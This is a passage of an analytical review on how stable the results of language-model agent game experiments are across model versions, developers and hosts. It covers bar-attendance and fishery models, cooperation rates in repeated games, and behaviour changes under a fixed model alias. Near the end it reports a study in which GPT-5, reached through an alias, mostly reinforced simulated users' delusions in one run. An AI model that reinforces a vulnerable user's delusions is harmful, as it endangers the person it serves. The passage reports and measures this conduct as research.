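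A study that uses copies of one model may also overstate the correlation among deployed agents, which run on several models. Suppose the 100 customers are 25 copies each of four models, with a correlation of *r* = 0.1 between copies of the same model and none between different models. At *p* = 0.55, the standard deviation is then 9 instead of 16, and the probability of overload is about 27 per cent instead of 37 per cent. The true difference is probably smaller, because different models are given the same history and tend to give similar answers.

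Diversity does not always help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for between one and six places. Combining different models with reinforcement learning increased overload when there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, and reduced it when there were places for more. The experiment is weak evidence about how current agents behave, because the models had at most 410 million parameters and a hand-written rule turned their forecasts into choices. But it shows that a comparison between two kinds of group can reverse when only the number of places changes.

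### Reactions to last week's attendance

Let *x* be the difference between attendance and capacity, and suppose customers answer each deviation with −*k* times itself:

*x*(next week) = −*k* × *x*(this week)

Ignoring random variation, a night with 70 customers (*x* = 10) leads to these deviations:

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8 | +10 | −8 | +6.4 | −5.1 | +4.1 |
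| *k* = 1.2 | +10 | −12 | +14.4 | −17.3 | +20.7 |

Attendance settles at 60 when *k* = 0.8 but swings ever more widely when *k* = 1.2, although the two kinds of customer differ only slightly. With 100 customers, *k* = 0.8 means that each one's probability of going falls by 0.8 percentage points for every extra person who attended last week. After a night with 70 customers, it falls from 0.60 to 0.52, compared with 0.48 when *k* = 1.2. To find this difference, a test of single agents would have to show them an attendance history and be precise enough to detect a gap of four percentage points.

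The swings cannot grow forever, because attendance cannot exceed 100 or fall below 0. In the example with *k* = 1.2, all 100 customers come in week 8, and attendance then alternates between 12 and 100. It averages 56, although neither value is close to that average. Even when attendance settles, feedback enlarges random fluctuations. If the independent choices of 100 customers add random variation with a standard deviation of 4.9 each week, attendance at *k* = 0.8 has a standard deviation of 8.2.

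In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for drivers who choose between two roads. Each road's travel time rises in proportion to its traffic, and all drivers shift towards the faster road by the same learning rule. If *b* is the share of traffic on one road at equilibrium and *a* combines total traffic with the speed of learning, the rule multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), which corresponds to −*k*. The equilibrium becomes unstable when *a* exceeds 2 / (*b*(1 − *b*)), which is 8 for an even split and 8.3 for a 60–40 split.

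Above that limit, traffic with an even equilibrium split alternates between two states. At the extreme, nearly everyone takes one road and then nearly everyone takes the other, and total travel time is almost twice the minimum. With an uneven split, enough traffic produces chaos. In all these cases the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, so a study that reported only this average could not distinguish stable traffic from chaos. Language models do not follow this learning rule, so the value 8 does not apply to them, but any group that reacts too strongly to the same signal can overshoot.

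### A limit in the fishery

Suppose each agent in the fishery takes the same amount every month. The table shows the tons of fish at the start of each month.

| Month | All five take 10 | Four take 10, one takes 11 | All five take 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 30, then empty |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | – |
| 6 | 100 | 38, then empty | – |

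If all five agents take 10 tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons every month. If they each take 11, they remove 55 tons in the first month, and the remaining 45 double to 90. The second catch leaves 35 tons, which double to 70, and the third leaves 15, which double to 30. In month four the agents ask for 55 tons again and empty the lake. If only one agent takes 11 tons a month and the others take 10, the lake empties in month six.

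Small excesses matter because the shortfall in the stock doubles each month. A constant total catch of *H* tons needs a stock of 2*H* tons to replace it. A catch of 55 tons therefore needs a stock of 110 tons, which is more than the lake can hold. The stock is 10 tons short of that level in the first month, then 20, 40 and 80 tons short in the next three.

The lake can run out of fish even when the average catch is safe. If all agents take 11 tons in odd months and 9 in even months, they average 10 over each pair of months, but the lake is empty in month five. When the lake is full, taking 9 tons instead of 10 adds no fish later, because the stock cannot grow beyond 100 tons.

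Away from the limit, agents can take more or less without changing the survival rate. Groups survive in every run if each member always takes 6 tons or always takes 9, and always collapse if each member takes 12 or 15. A survival rate of 0 or 100 per cent can therefore stay correct even when behaviour changes a lot, but it doesn't show those changes.

The most important assumption is that the agents do not adjust. A group that takes 55 tons in January can keep the stock at 90 tons by taking 45 a month from then on, or let it recover by taking less. For the stock to recover, the catch has to fall by more than half a ton for every ton missing from a full lake. The danger in the fishery is that agents react too weakly, while in the bar it is that they react too strongly, so a new version that reacts more strongly to the previous round could do better in the fishery and worse in the bar.

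Retaliation can create a similar tipping point in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two players in a ten-round game each cooperate with probability 0.99 in every round until one defects, after which both defect for the rest of the game. They both cooperate in all ten rounds in 82 per cent of games. If the probability is 0.95, they do so in only 36 per cent. If the players ignore each other's moves, the same four-point drop in probability lowers the expected cooperation rate by four points.

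### Why averages may last longer

Classical work on the bar problem gives a reason to expect some findings to hold when the models change. In Arthur's original version, each customer has several rules for predicting attendance, such as the average of recent weeks, and follows the one that has worked best so far. Attendance fluctuates around the bar's capacity of 60 even though nobody knows anyone else's rules. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* explains that more rules recommend going after attendance falls below capacity, and fewer do after it rises above. If language models respond the same way, average attendance should stay near capacity when one version replaces another.

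Customers need to do very little to produce this result, since even random choice fills the bar to capacity on average. Challet and colleagues show that customers who pick their prediction rules at random also fill it to capacity on average. About 60 per cent of the possible predictions are below capacity, so these customers go about 60 per cent of the time.

The same research finds that fluctuations depend heavily on how the agents decide. *The Minority Game* (Moro) reviews simulations in which players remember which side won in the last *m* rounds. The average split is even for any memory length, but the size of the fluctuations depends on 2^*m* / *N*, where *N* is the number of players. With 101 players who remember two rounds, this ratio is 0.04, and the fluctuations are much larger than if everyone tossed a coin. With a memory of five or six rounds, the ratio is near 0.5, where fluctuations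 are smallest and the group does better than it would by tossing coins.

Even average attendance is stable only under certain conditions. Challet's *Minority mechanisms in models of agents learning collectively a resource level* finds that customers' available strategies must, on average, recommend going to the bar about as often as capacity allows. If the average recommendation differs from capacity by more than a certain limit, attendance never converges to capacity, however many customers there are. For a bar with places for 60 per cent of customers, the paper's formula puts this limit at about 14 percentage points if customers remember whether the bar was crowded in each of the last two weeks, and 3.5 points if they remember the last six. A ten-point change in the average recommendation could therefore be harmless with two weeks of memory but not with six.

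Other studies of the bar problem find further exceptions. The way customers choose among their strategies also affects attendance, and *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics* (Cohen and Restrepo, 2023) describes cases in which attendance is always too high or always too low. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* cites a proof that average attendance lies between half the population and capacity, here between 50 and 60. According to *El Farol Revisited*, the average converges to the limit that customers perceive, which may differ from the actual limit. If a new model version interprets the same rules more cautiously and behaves as if the bar held 50, average attendance could fall to 50 even though the customers respond to crowding as before.

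Language models also lack the running scores that make Arthur's customers abandon a rule that keeps failing. They can respond to crowding only through the history in their prompt. If they react only to last week's attendance, as in the feedback example, they offset part of any change in their inclination to go. For example, if a new version would send ten more customers the week after attendance of exactly 60, and *k* = 0.8, average attendance rises by 10 / (1 + 0.8), or about 5.6. If the agents ignore the history, it rises by the full ten.

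The theory therefore implies that average attendance should be the most durable finding, provided that agents see past attendance and respond to it. The size of fluctuations should be fragile because it depends on correlation, memory and the strength of reactions, all of which can change without moving the average. The frequency of overload is fragile when average attendance is close to capacity, and a survival rate is fragile when the catch is close to what the lake can replace. A ranking of two designs is fragile if a small change in capacity or behaviour would reverse it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the fishery, nothing like crowding pulls average behaviour back to a fixed level, so the classical results give no reason to expect a cooperation rate or an average catch to stay the same when the model changes.

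## Experiments that compare model versions and providers in the same games

When researchers test several model versions in the same games, the cooperation rate usually changes a great deal from one version to the next. Affonso made the most detailed comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and collecting 826,990 decisions. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most often, in 71.5 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 Nano least often, in only 1.5 per cent. The models' scores for coordination and strategic depth varied much less.

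### How the 25 models played

Affonso built the prompts as Akata and colleagues did. Affonso chose the two option letters at random from six pairs, so that a preference for one letter could not be mistaken for cooperation. All trials used temperature 1.0 and no system prompt.

Sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials planned for each combination of players and game. The fixed strategies included tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Nine larger models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the fixed strategies, once per game.

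The coordination score is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match. The strategic-depth score comes from games in which players must reason about each other's reasoning, such as guessing two-thirds of the average guess. Affonso measures how much the models differ with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Calculated from the 25 published cooperation rates, it is about 0.52.

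The models' scores for coordination and strategic depth are similar only in comparison with their cooperation scores. Coordination scores range from 0.62 to 0.85 and depth scores from 0.54 to 0.90, so using one model's coordination score to estimate another's could give an error of up to 0.23. The coordination games also include matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Good players match half the time in that game but nearly always in a game that rewards both for matching, so an average over both kinds of game can hide differences in each.

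### Gaps in the published data

The text describes 54,560 trials for the small models and about 3,300 for the large ones, nearly 58,000 in all, but the stated total is 51,906. The catalogue of models matches the stated total, with 47,969 small-model trials and 3,937 large-model trials, so about 12 per cent of the planned small-model trials are missing. Unreadable answers cannot explain the gap, because Affonso puts them below 1 per cent. The shortfall matters little because the differences between models are so large, unless the missing trials come mainly from particular opponents.

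It is also unclear which games the cooperation rate covers. Affonso lists ten cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games, a commons dilemma, a game about splitting a restaurant bill and the El Farol bar game. One figure labels the rates as prisoner's dilemma results, while the supplement describes them as averages over all ten games. Neither gives separate results for the El Farol bar game or the commons dilemma.

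The average may not include the El Farol bar game. According to the methods section, El Farol ran for twenty rounds. But in the supplement, the number of moves that followed an opponent's cooperation or defection comes to exactly nine per game for all 25 models. Since the first move has no earlier move to follow, every game behind the cooperation rates must have lasted ten rounds, so either the El Farol games are missing or they were shorter than stated. The study is strong evidence about games like the prisoner's dilemma, but it provides no evidence about bar attendance or the survival of a shared resource.

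### Changes from one version to the next

The fairest comparison is between models of the same size from the same developer, because they also faced the same kinds of opponents. The table groups Affonso's cooperation rates by developer and model size.

| Product line | Opponents | Cooperation rate by version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | models and fixed strategies | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
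| OpenAI Nano | models and fixed strategies | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| Google Flash | models and fixed strategies | 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| OpenAI full size | fixed strategies | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Pro | fixed strategies | 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | fixed strategies | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | fixed strategies | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

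These lines contain ten steps from one tested version to the next. The cooperation rate changed by more than ten points in eight of them, and the median change was about 20 points, so a reader who could tolerate an error of ten points would usually have had to discard the old figure after one step. The rate rose in five steps and fell in five, so the reader could not have corrected the figure by assuming a steady trend.

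Affonso's best-known result is that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent "across four model generations". The series runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so it covers three generations and also moves from larger to smaller models. Among the Mini models alone, the rate still fell by 44 points. But not all OpenAI models showed this decline. The full-size GPT-5.4 had a cooperation rate of 48.4 per cent, close to that of GPT-4.1.

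The full-size models give better evidence of instability than the headline series. GPT-5.3 cooperated in 23.0 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 29), and GPT-5.4 in 48.4 per cent (40 to 57). Anyone who tested only GPT-5.3 would have concluded that OpenAI's large models had stopped cooperating, but results from GPT-5.4, the next version tested, would have contradicted that conclusion.

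The paper wrongly warns that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. With GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls to about an eighth of its former level, and defection rises from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is less than double.

The rise in cooperation from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's models is easier to interpret because all of them are from the Flash line. In the Pro line, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

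Anthropic's four larger models all score between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, which Affonso takes as a sign of unusually consistent training. The contrast with GPT models is real, since versions as close as 5.3 and 5.4 differ by 25 points. But the Claude models cover only the short period from version 4.5 to version 4.6, so these results cannot show whether Claude models from 2024 or late 2026 would score the same.

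### How much the opponents contribute

A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperated in the previous round, *p_C* the model's cooperation rate after such a round, and *p_D* its rate after an opponent's defection. From round two onwards, its overall rate is

*a* × *p_C* + (1 − *a*) × *p_D*

Affonso publishes the numbers needed to calculate this for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the rates were 68.5 and 5.1 per cent. But Opus played only against fixed strategies, which had cooperated in 72 per cent of the previous rounds. Haiku also played against other small models, and its opponents overall had cooperated in 50 per cent.

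The formula gives 68 per cent for Opus and 37 per cent for Haiku. Haiku's rate would have been about 51 per cent if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 points to 17. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the design, because a more cooperative model also gets more cooperation from opponents such as tit-for-tat. Still, the "30 percentage point gap" that Affonso reports between Anthropic's small and large models partly reflects which opponents they played.

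The same check supports the decline in OpenAI's small models. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67.2 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Mini 10.5 per cent and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 per cent. No mix of opponents could bring either GPT-5 model's cooperation rate near 50 per cent. Between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the cooperation rate rose from 12.5 to 83.6 per cent after an opponent cooperated, but fell from 6.1 to 0.3 per cent after an opponent defected.

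A model's beliefs about its opponent may also matter. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that models cooperate with apparent copies of themselves because they expect the copy to choose as they do. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. Affonso's prompts mention only "another player", so the rates may not hold for a company that tells its agents they are working with copies of the same model.

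Prompt wording also limits what these comparisons can show. Affonso planned to test cover stories, stated goals and personalities but did not run those conditions at scale. The 76-point change that Ye and colleagues produced by reformatting a persona is larger than any step in the table above. A change between two versions under one prompt could therefore be larger, smaller or reversed under another.

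### The final round

All the prompts said how many rounds the game would last, which made clear when a player could defect without being punished. In the experiments with people that Affonso cites, cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10 and 20 per cent, but the models' rates varied far more widely.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
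| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes models that keep cooperating to the end, such as Opus 4.6, from those that build up trust and then exploit it, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Opus's cooperation rate of 57 per cent in the last round is what we would expect if it treated round ten like any other and about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, so the rate does not mean that Opus hesitated. Opus might have treated the last round this way because it values cooperation for its own sake, or because it did not reason backwards from the end of the game. Affonso favours the first explanation, because the models mention fairness in their written reasoning, but acknowledges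 that the experiment cannot rule out the second.

The final-round results also show that two model versions with similar averages can behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have almost the same overall cooperation rate, 69.0 and 70.9 per cent, but the older version's cooperation almost halved in round ten and the newer version's did not change. The difference in the last round is 27 percentage points, nearly four standard errors if the games are independent. A finding about last-round betrayal in Sonnet 4.5 would therefore not carry over to 4.6, even though a finding about average cooperation would.

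The abstract's claim that Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57 per cent cooperation in the final round therefore leaves out Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 also defects suddenly, so this behaviour is not specific to Google. The supplement reports only 7 to 20 games per model, which would make these figures very uncertain. That count cannot be right, because the 56.9 per cent rate for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 41 of 72 games and is impossible with seven.

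Models from different developers also behave differently when there is no known last round. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which researchers from King's College London and the University of Oxford collected more than 30,000 decisions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played in clearly different ways when they were given only the probability that the game would end after each round.

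### Developer, size and reasoning as predictors

If the developer predicted cooperation well, a finding about one Claude or GPT model would carry over to its successors, but the evidence for a general effect of the developer is weak. Affonso calls provider identity "the dominant predictor", but the supporting table contains only averages and ranges. A calculation from the 25 published rates attributes about 40 per cent of the variance to differences between developers, while dividing the 25 models into seven groups at random would account for 25 per cent on average ((7 − 1) / (25 − 1)).

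Most of the pattern comes from Anthropic. Cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's six, so for these two companies the developer does little to predict how often a model cooperates. Affonso found the same when comparing the wording of the models' reasoning. The silhouette score is positive if a model's text resembles that of its developer's other models more than that of other developers' models, and negative if it resembles it less. The score averaged 0.48 for Anthropic, −0.60 for OpenAI and 0.001 over all developers.

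Within a generation, size is a somewhat better guide to how often a model reciprocates. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4.1 cooperated 72 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 63 per cent and GPT-4.1 Nano 35 per cent. Anthropic's larger models also reciprocated more than Haiku. But Gemini 3 Flash reciprocated slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.3, a full-size model, reciprocated only 34 per cent of the time.

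Switching on reasoning hardly changed the cooperation rate in the two models that Affonso tested both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of rounds without reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. With reasoning on, both models forgave less and had higher strategic-depth scores. The third pair, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, differed by almost six points, but they were trained separately, so the difference may have other causes. The study does not break its results down by game, so it cannot show whether reasoning models cooperate less in public-goods games than in the prisoner's dilemma.

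### Two bar experiments with language models

The El Farol bar experiments provide much less evidence about the effect of changing the model, because *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* ran all 20 agents on one snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, at temperature 0.7. The prompt described the bar and the agent's position but gave no task, yet most agents walked to the bar. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, the number of agents inside settled slightly above 12, the point at which the bar becomes uncomfortable.

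Agents inside the bar reacted to crowding, choosing to stay in 76.5 per cent of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4 per cent when it was crowded. This fits the theoretical expectation that attendance stays near capacity when agents respond to crowding, although attendance here remained above capacity. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", the agents stopped gathering in groups before they went in. The gathering therefore depends on what the model has learned about bars and libraries, and a model with different training could behave differently. The study leaves open whether larger models would settle closer to the ideal number.

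Mori and Johnson varied the model across 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, in which the agents could not communicate. Their small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and their large models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four agents and two places, large models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and small models in 53.8 per cent. Agents that tossed a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

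Taken at face value, these results imply that a study with small models would understate by 19 points the overload that larger ones cause. But Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in the method of adding randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also belong to different generations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age.

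Two of Mori and Johnson's results also conflict, unless they describe different runs. Every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so the average agent in the large-model groups must have taken part in one in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Mori and Johnson sorted their agents into types by behaviour and classed 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models as "Aggressive". But the 42 agents of that type took part in overloads in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average, so the 19 could not have averaged more than 46 per cent, even if the other 23 had never taken part in one.

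The agents' personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. With three agents and one place, groups of large models overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds when told to be cautious, 70 per cent when told to be contrarian, 81 per cent when told to follow trends and 89 per cent when told to be optimistic. Neither bar study reliably estimates how much attendance or overload changes when one model version replaces another, but Mori and Johnson say their results "may not replicate with newer checkpoints".

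### Older GPT models and competitive games

Akata and colleagues' experiments offer a starting point for a longer comparison. Mori and Johnson summarise them as showing that GPT-4 was "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in repeated games and did poorly when it had to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, for example, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. They can share the benefits by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to do so.

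Later OpenAI models have remained unforgiving. In Affonso's data, GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of its opponents' defections, GPT-5.3 after 1.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 after 4.8 per cent. The pattern is not specific to OpenAI, because 20 of the 25 models cooperated after less than 10 per cent of defections. It is harder to tell whether newer models have learned to take turns, because Affonso included the battle of the sexes but published only an average over all six coordination games.

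*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong that successive early GPT models came closer to satisfying textbook axioms of rationality in individual choices. This fits Affonso's finding that recent models resemble each other in games of strategic reasoning. We can't infer from this trend how cooperation changed, because a rational player may cooperate early in a repeated game to build a reputation or defect from the start.

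Two models can behave differently even in a competitive game. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one of 30, although its bids were close to its valuation. Affonso reports that models bid truthfully in this kind of auction, and the two findings are compatible if "truthful" allows a small margin. In every trial with either model, the item went to the bidder who valued it most, so that result carried over from one model to the other even though exact truthfulness did not.

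Their bargaining experiment gave a similar result. When the two models negotiated freely, they reached agreement in about 97 and 93 per cent of 30 trials. A structured protocol for making offers raised both rates to 100 per cent, and an automatic check of the agents' messages reduced the variation in both models' outcomes. An earlier analysis had shown a much larger gap in free negotiation, but Albayaydh and Zhao then found that their software had failed to recognise some of the agreements. Researchers comparing two versions can therefore mistake differences in how the models phrase their answers for differences in how they play.

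### The same model on different hosts

Affonso reached 14 models through their developers' own endpoints, two through Google's cloud and nine through the reseller OpenRouter. No model ran on more than one endpoint, so each model's published rate includes any effect of its endpoint. The rise in Google's Flash line cannot come from a switch of endpoint, because all those models ran through OpenRouter. But Pro ran through Google's cloud, so differences between Flash and Pro could come from the endpoint as well as the model.

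Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Affonso reached through OpenRouter, cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 22.2 per cent after an opponent defected. It was the only one of the 25 models that cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation. The cause could be the model's training or the way the host ran it.

A direct test would keep the version, prompt and opponents fixed and change only the host. It would need about 400 independent choices from each host to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference near a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. Rounds within a game depend on each other, so the safest approach would be to play 400 games per host and compare the opening moves. Affonso paid an average of 1.4 cents per trial with this model, so 400 games would cost less than six dollars per host at that rate. Rounding differences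 alone should shift a cooperation rate by much less than ten points, so a gap that large would suggest that the hosts differ in some other way, such as their settings or hidden instructions.

### Which findings carried over

Effects have kept their direction more consistently than their size. In Affonso's data, 24 of the 25 models cooperated more after an opponent cooperated than after it defected, across all the generations tested. All nine models with published round-by-round figures cooperated less in the last round than in the first. The structured protocol improved bargaining for both models that Albayaydh and Zhao tested.

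An effect can have the same direction in two models but be negligible in one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, while GPT-5 Nano was only about one point more likely. The finding that "language models reciprocate" is technically true of both, but a designer could not rely on it to build cooperation with GPT-5 Nano. For practical purposes, a comparison should specify a minimum effect size as well as a direction.

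Cooperation levels changed from one model generation to the next, except between the two latest generations of Claude Sonnet and Opus. The ranking of developers by cooperation also changed, for example among their small models.

| Models compared | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% | 56.8% |

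All six models played under the same design. An early study would have found that OpenAI's small model cooperated far more than Google's, but two generations later Google's cooperated more, by an even wider margin. If a comparison counts as valid until the order reverses, this finding stopped being valid somewhere between the second and third rows.

Low forgiveness and the narrow range of coordination scores did hold up fairly well. This is plausibly because forgiveness was already close to zero in most models and had little room to fall, and because both players in coordination games usually gain from the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer can train a model towards mutual benefit or individual advantage, and either will look like sensible play.

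Capability scores are unlikely to predict which way cooperation will move, so anyone who wants to know how a new version cooperates has to run the game again. Affonso states that cooperation cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks, but the study does not compare its cooperation rates with any outside benchmark, so the evidence is indirect. If newer versions are generally more capable, greater capability went with less cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line, more in Google's Flash line and almost no change in Claude Opus. Cooperation fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3, then rose again with GPT-5.4. No single rule linking higher capability to more or less cooperation fits all these results, although capability might still matter in combination with a developer's training methods.

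## Repeated tests of a model under an unchanged name

Affonso's 25 models all had different names, so it was clear which model produced each result. But a researcher who calls an alias, or a customer who uses a chatbot, can get a different model under the same name. Several teams have looked for such changes by repeating a test months later. The tests described here cover arithmetic, opinion surveys, conversations with delusional users and the grading of answers, and none is a game with payoffs. Their results show that behaviour under one name can change within months, but not how much cooperation or survival rates in a game would change.

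### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both versions of GPT-4 went by that name, but OpenAI offered each version of the models as a dated snapshot, so the researchers knew which one they were testing. They gave the models 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked them to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

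The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite (not prime). It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell only from 59.6 per cent in March to 51.0 per cent in June. Most of the drop with the instruction therefore occurred because it produced written reasoning in March but not in June.

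Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the models' behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. They explain that a model gains its abilities in a long and expensive first phase of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

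An earlier form of the test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Adding 500 composite numbers showed that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the earlier test contained only primes, this change in the model's usual guess had looked like a collapse in skill.

The scores of 84 and 51 per cent come from the later, balanced test, on which a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The March version, which scored 84 per cent, must therefore have done more than guess. This is compatible with the critics' result, because they removed every composite number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95 per cent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version recognised easy cases, such as the even number 16,450.

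The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less for an agent game study, which reports what agents do. If a new version can still cooperate but no longer does under the study's prompt, the published cooperation rate is wrong for that version.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a single version's answers changed when they repeated the test. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey of 1,506 questions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8 per cent of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. The repeated runs show that random variation explains only a small part of the 27 per cent.

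Many answers can also change while average accuracy stays about the same. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point between versions, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. The newer version corrected some errors and made new ones.

Some of the largest changes came from the format of the answers. In March, 52 per cent of GPT-4's solutions to programming problems ran as submitted. This fell to 10 per cent in June, when the model had started to put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70 per cent of the problems, while the March version still solved 52 per cent. A program that extracts a catch or a choice from an agent's reply can fail for the same reason, much as Albayaydh and Zhao's software missed some agreements.

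The team chose its tasks to show that substantial change can happen on simple questions, so these tests do not show how common large changes are. Chen and colleagues report that ChatLog, which also recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, mostly found shifts of less than 5 per cent on common benchmarks.

### GPT-5 through the same alias, two months apart

A later test of an alias found a complete reversal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

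In early October 2025 the team ran 14 of these conversations with GPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest and compared them with mid-August conversations that had started from the same 14 prompts. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar order of magnitude.

The August and October runs may have differed in more than their dates. The August results came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, who later became a co-author of the study. Kirgis and colleagues say that SpiralBench calls models through their providers' endpoints. The October calls went through the reseller OpenRouter. The two runs may also have used different settings or different versions of the model that played the user.

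The best evidence against these explanations is that GPT-4o, tested through its own alias, behaved about the same in both months. A general change in the simulated user, the grading or the route should have affected both models. Some difference between the runs could have affected only GPT-5, but an update behind the alias is the more likely cause. Such an update would be consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which says the alias "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so the model behind it is supposed to change when ChatGPT's snapshot changes.

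The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The comparison between August and October relies on grades from another GPT-5 model. Human graders who read the October conversations scored helpful behaviour at 5.05 per turn and harmful behaviour at 1.95, a ratio of only 2.6 to one.

The same study compared the programming interface with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages in by hand. The scores are averages from the human graders.

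| Model | Route | Harmful behaviour per turn | Helpful behaviour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
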